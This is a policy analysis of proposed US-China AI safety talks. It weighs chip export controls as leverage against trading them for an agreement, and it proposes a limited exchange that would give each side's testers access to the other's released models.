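Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, made the main case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Writing shortly before the May summit, he argued that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He wanted American negotiators to discuss only safety while Washington closed every gap in its chip controls.

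His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

McGuire worked on this policy at the time, but he had also helped shape the controls that the Chinese were complaining about. Diplomats are likely to object to whatever hurts their country, and MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates for how the meeting went. The September talks are a better test of his claim. Beijing agreed to a dialogue and a channel that brought it no technology, which it had little reason to do if technology was all it wanted. It may still hope to raise chips later.

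Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks also give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

McGuire expects pressure to work. He put China about eight months behind the United States and thought it would refuse limits on its own models while it believed it could catch up. If tighter controls stretched the American lead to 18 or 24 months, he expects that Beijing would fear American models enough to want limits on them. He also expects that it would comply with an agreement, because Washington could detect cheating and punish it.

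A rough calculation suggests a smaller lead. Rhodium Group expects strict controls to double the American advantage in compute in 2027. Better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year, so a lab with half the compute would take seven or eight months to make up the difference, or less if its chip supply was growing. On these assumptions, the American lead would reach about 16 months at most.

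Even a longer lead might not bring an agreement. By 1961 the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, yet McGuire himself writes that nuclear negotiations produced nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis the following year. Washington would also have to accept limits on American models when it was furthest ahead and had the least need for them.

### Offering to loosen the controls

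Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023 but has since changed his mind. He told The Wire China in May that the controls had slowed China a little but left it only six months behind. He wouldn't drop them for nothing, but he would consider loosening them in return for an agreement to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

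Under his plan, each government would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow open weights for powerful models. He thinks other countries would have to follow, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

Mallaby bases his optimism partly on an eight-day trip to China, where he had about 30 conversations and people raised AI safety without his prompting. He admits this was not a survey. His Chinese translator warned him that the elite talks about safety but the Communist Party has little interest in anything but speeding up. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told him that a treaty on AI would be harder to write than one on nuclear weapons, which are easy to define, because the same AI model can do both legitimate and harmful work.

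McGuire, Mallaby's most informed critic, debated him on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. Mallaby argued that in 2022 Washington had to choose between denying AI to China and recruiting China to help deny it to terrorists. McGuire replied that Biden's officials had considered managing AI jointly with China and thought it much riskier than a large American lead.

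He also expects the controls to hurt more each year. He estimates that Huawei will make at most 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's best chip is about five times weaker than Nvidia's, and its own plans imply that the gap will grow to 17 times in two years.

McGuire conceded that Chinese companies could legally train models on American cloud services, a loophole that Mallaby thought outweighed the controls. The November rule on remote access narrows that loophole, which weakens Mallaby's claim that the controls can't work. But it also makes relief from the controls worth more to Beijing, which would help the exchange he proposes.

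The two men agree on more than the debate suggests. Both would talk to Beijing, and both favour limits on powerful open-weight models. McGuire even cited a precedent for cooperation. During the Cold War, the United States quietly worked with Moscow on permissive action links, coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon.

They disagree about whether Washington should trade away its chip controls. Beijing would have to give up a lot in the trade Mallaby proposes, since its October draft offers automatic licences for the open releases he wants to stop. But Washington might also make concessions for something Beijing was going to do anyway. A Chinese chief executive told Mallaby he wasn't sure how much longer his company could keep its models open. Mallaby answers that an agreement would still be worth having, because Beijing might restrict a dangerous model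 at home while letting it spread abroad.

### Leaving bargaining out of it

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want experts to use the AI dialogue to compare ways of finding and reducing risks, not to negotiate. Neither side would act only because the other does. Their model is the 2024 statement that humans would stay in charge of nuclear weapons. Each government would have kept them in charge anyway, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so.

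They would keep three subjects off the agenda:

- **Chip controls.** Any talks about these should proceed separately.
- **Pressure on China to abandon open models.** Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its companies. The experts could still discuss how to make open models safer.
- **Chinese access to American models.** Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and the analyst Paul Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

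They mention a rumour that Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership committee, might attend for China. They suggest that Washington send someone of equal rank, along with technical experts from the main agencies. In September both sides relied on their trade negotiators instead.

This approach probably suits exchanges of test methods and warnings. But by design it can produce only what each government is already willing to do, so it cannot get a reluctant government to agree to more.

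MacCarthy (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal on his own in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. He describes each country as moving towards banning the other's models. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow surveillance, and two US House committees are investigating Chinese models. A US ban on Chinese models would be expensive for American companies such as Airbnb, which reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.

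He proposes that a neutral body write safety standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would then test models from both countries, and websites could host a foreign open model only if it passed. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

Such tests could reassure a company that wants to use a foreign model, but they would do less to reassure a government that fears how its rival will use a model that works perfectly. A certificate for an open model also means little once someone has removed the model's safeguards. MacCarthy also recognises that Washington might want a ban to protect American companies from competition, in which case it would not welcome a fair test.

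Jamison is more interested in foreign customers than in an agreement. While Beijing restricts foreign access to its models, he wants Washington to spread American AI as widely as possible, although he would still deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals. If most countries depended on American models, Washington would have more influence over technical standards, but he doesn't explain why this would lead Beijing to accept limits.

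His premise has also weakened since the summer, because the October draft leaves most routes to Chinese models open. And American models now look less dependable. MacCarthy writes that since the June order on Fable and Mythos, other countries know they could lose access to an American model overnight.

### Does Beijing make cooperation depend on chips?

Chinese officials object strongly to the chip controls, but they have not publicly made talks on AI safety conditional on relief. On November 17, the day after Washington filed its rule on remote access, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the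 commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation. Neither statement threatened the AI dialogue.

Two days later, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI's security risks. In Xinhua's account, he set no condition about chips, although he described the relationship as grounded in "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai came closer to linking the two subjects in May, when they called chips the most easily checked test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. They thought China was willing to discuss safety but unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair access to the market. In their view, giving Washington a share of the revenue and letting it test the chips would mean accepting its authority over the supply chain.

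The researchers aren't officials, but their position is consistent with Beijing's actions. Beijing talks about AI risks without getting chips in return. However, it might well want relief from chip restrictions before accepting limits on its own companies, since it would be giving up something valuable.

### What past pressure has produced

Washington has made the clearest concessions under pressure over technology. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision three months later. CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw the reversal as a sign that the controls were hurting American exporters, speeding up China's own chip development and exposing the United States to retaliation over critical minerals.

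China's rare-earth controls that autumn gave it more leverage. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) writes that the controls "spooked" Washington into seeking a détente over technology. He thinks the détente may sacrifice a lasting American advantage for short-term calm. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200 chip.

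Beijing retaliated again in June 2026, after the Pentagon added more Chinese companies to its list of those it links to the Chinese military. It imposed export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) describes this as a tit-for-tat move. Beijing also barred 46 companies from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). Planning for the AI talks continued.

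Beijing can also retaliate by being slow to deliver what it has promised. Rare-earth shipments in November were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said in the same report that the Chinese have learned to keep their promises "step by step". Delivering gradually leaves Beijing something to withhold if Washington gets tougher.

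Some evidence suggests that pressure might work. According to Fudan University, Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and Chinese alarm about Mythos fits that explanation. But McGuire writes that Beijing had long wanted an AI dialogue, so the American lead can't be the whole reason. Beijing was also frightened by what Mythos could do, and that doesn't show that tighter chip controls would have the same effect.

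Easing export controls has had mixed results too. Beijing's objections held up the H200 sales that Washington had approved, as Brookings notes, although by July Beijing was asking Nvidia for some of the chips. Beijing evidently places some value on chips, but less if they come with American conditions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts the controls' value in negotiations on other grounds, arguing that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

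### A smaller exchange: access for testers

The two governments could start with a trade that involves no chips. Each would let the other's testers use its released models, and both would exempt that work from their export controls. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, suggests that the two countries cooperate on assessing AI systems, because the work would be largely technical and both already have experience with it.

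| | Washington gives | Beijing gives |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One named Chinese laboratory may use released American models, such as Anthropic's Fable series, through an API | American government testers may use each restricted model through an API for 14 days before its weights go online |
| Exemption | A published licence exception that protects the testers from any later order against foreign users | No licence or registration for test software, results and records; permission to travel for the staff involved |
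| Left out | Mythos, all weights and all chips | Unpublished weights, training data and training methods |

China would gain more access than the United States, because American companies officially bar Chinese users, although many get in through foreign proxies, while Americans can already download most of China's best models. Americans would gain a guaranteed chance to find dangerous abilities before anyone could download the weights. British and American testers had that chance with Kimi K3, but nothing requires the next developer to wait for testing before releasing its weights.

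Washington's main worry would be distillation. That can take millions of queries, whereas testers could run many safety tests with a few thousand. Access capped at, say, 50,000 answers per model would be much less useful for copying and would add little to what Chinese developers can already get through proxies.

#### Who could block it

The Commerce Department would have to write the exception while members of both parties in Congress pressed for a harder line. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead, and opponents could say the same about access to models. The companies could also refuse, since an exception would allow them to admit Chinese testers but wouldn't force them to, and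 Amodei has already turned down one Chinese request.

Security officials in Beijing could object to a state laboratory sending its test questions to an American company, since the questions might reveal what China knows about a weapon or a software flaw. The commerce ministry might not want to give up discretion it is only now gaining. Chinese developers would dislike the wait, because users soon move on to newer open models. They also have reason to fear bad publicity, since US government researchers have published how easily DeepSeek's safeguards can be bypassed.

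#### What would make the promises credible

It is easy to check whether testers have access to a model, but harder to know whether the developer has given them a specially cautious version. American testers could open ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the version they were given. Chinese testers would need a written right to do the same, because American companies don't accept ordinary Chinese customers.

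Both exemptions should be in published rules, since a letter was enough to shut off Fable and Mythos. Requiring thirty days' notice before either side withdrew would give the testers time to finish their work. The two governments could also agree to show test results to the developer first and to keep secret any instructions for causing harm.

The two governments could begin by exempting one model each for 90 days, then add more if both had kept their word. If either government ended its exemption, the other's would lapse. Neither would lose much, so the arrangement would require little trust. Beijing also seems to prefer moving in stages.

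Trade disputes would be the bigger threat to testing, because the same negotiators handle both. The two governments would need to promise not to suspend testing over tariffs, chips or rare earths.

A trial would also test McGuire's claim better than one meeting in Geneva. If the Chinese laboratory used its access while Beijing kept delaying the Americans' 14 days, McGuire would have a strong case that Beijing uses safety cooperation to gain technology. If Beijing kept to the terms through the next dispute over chips, Mallaby would have a better argument for trying a larger trade.
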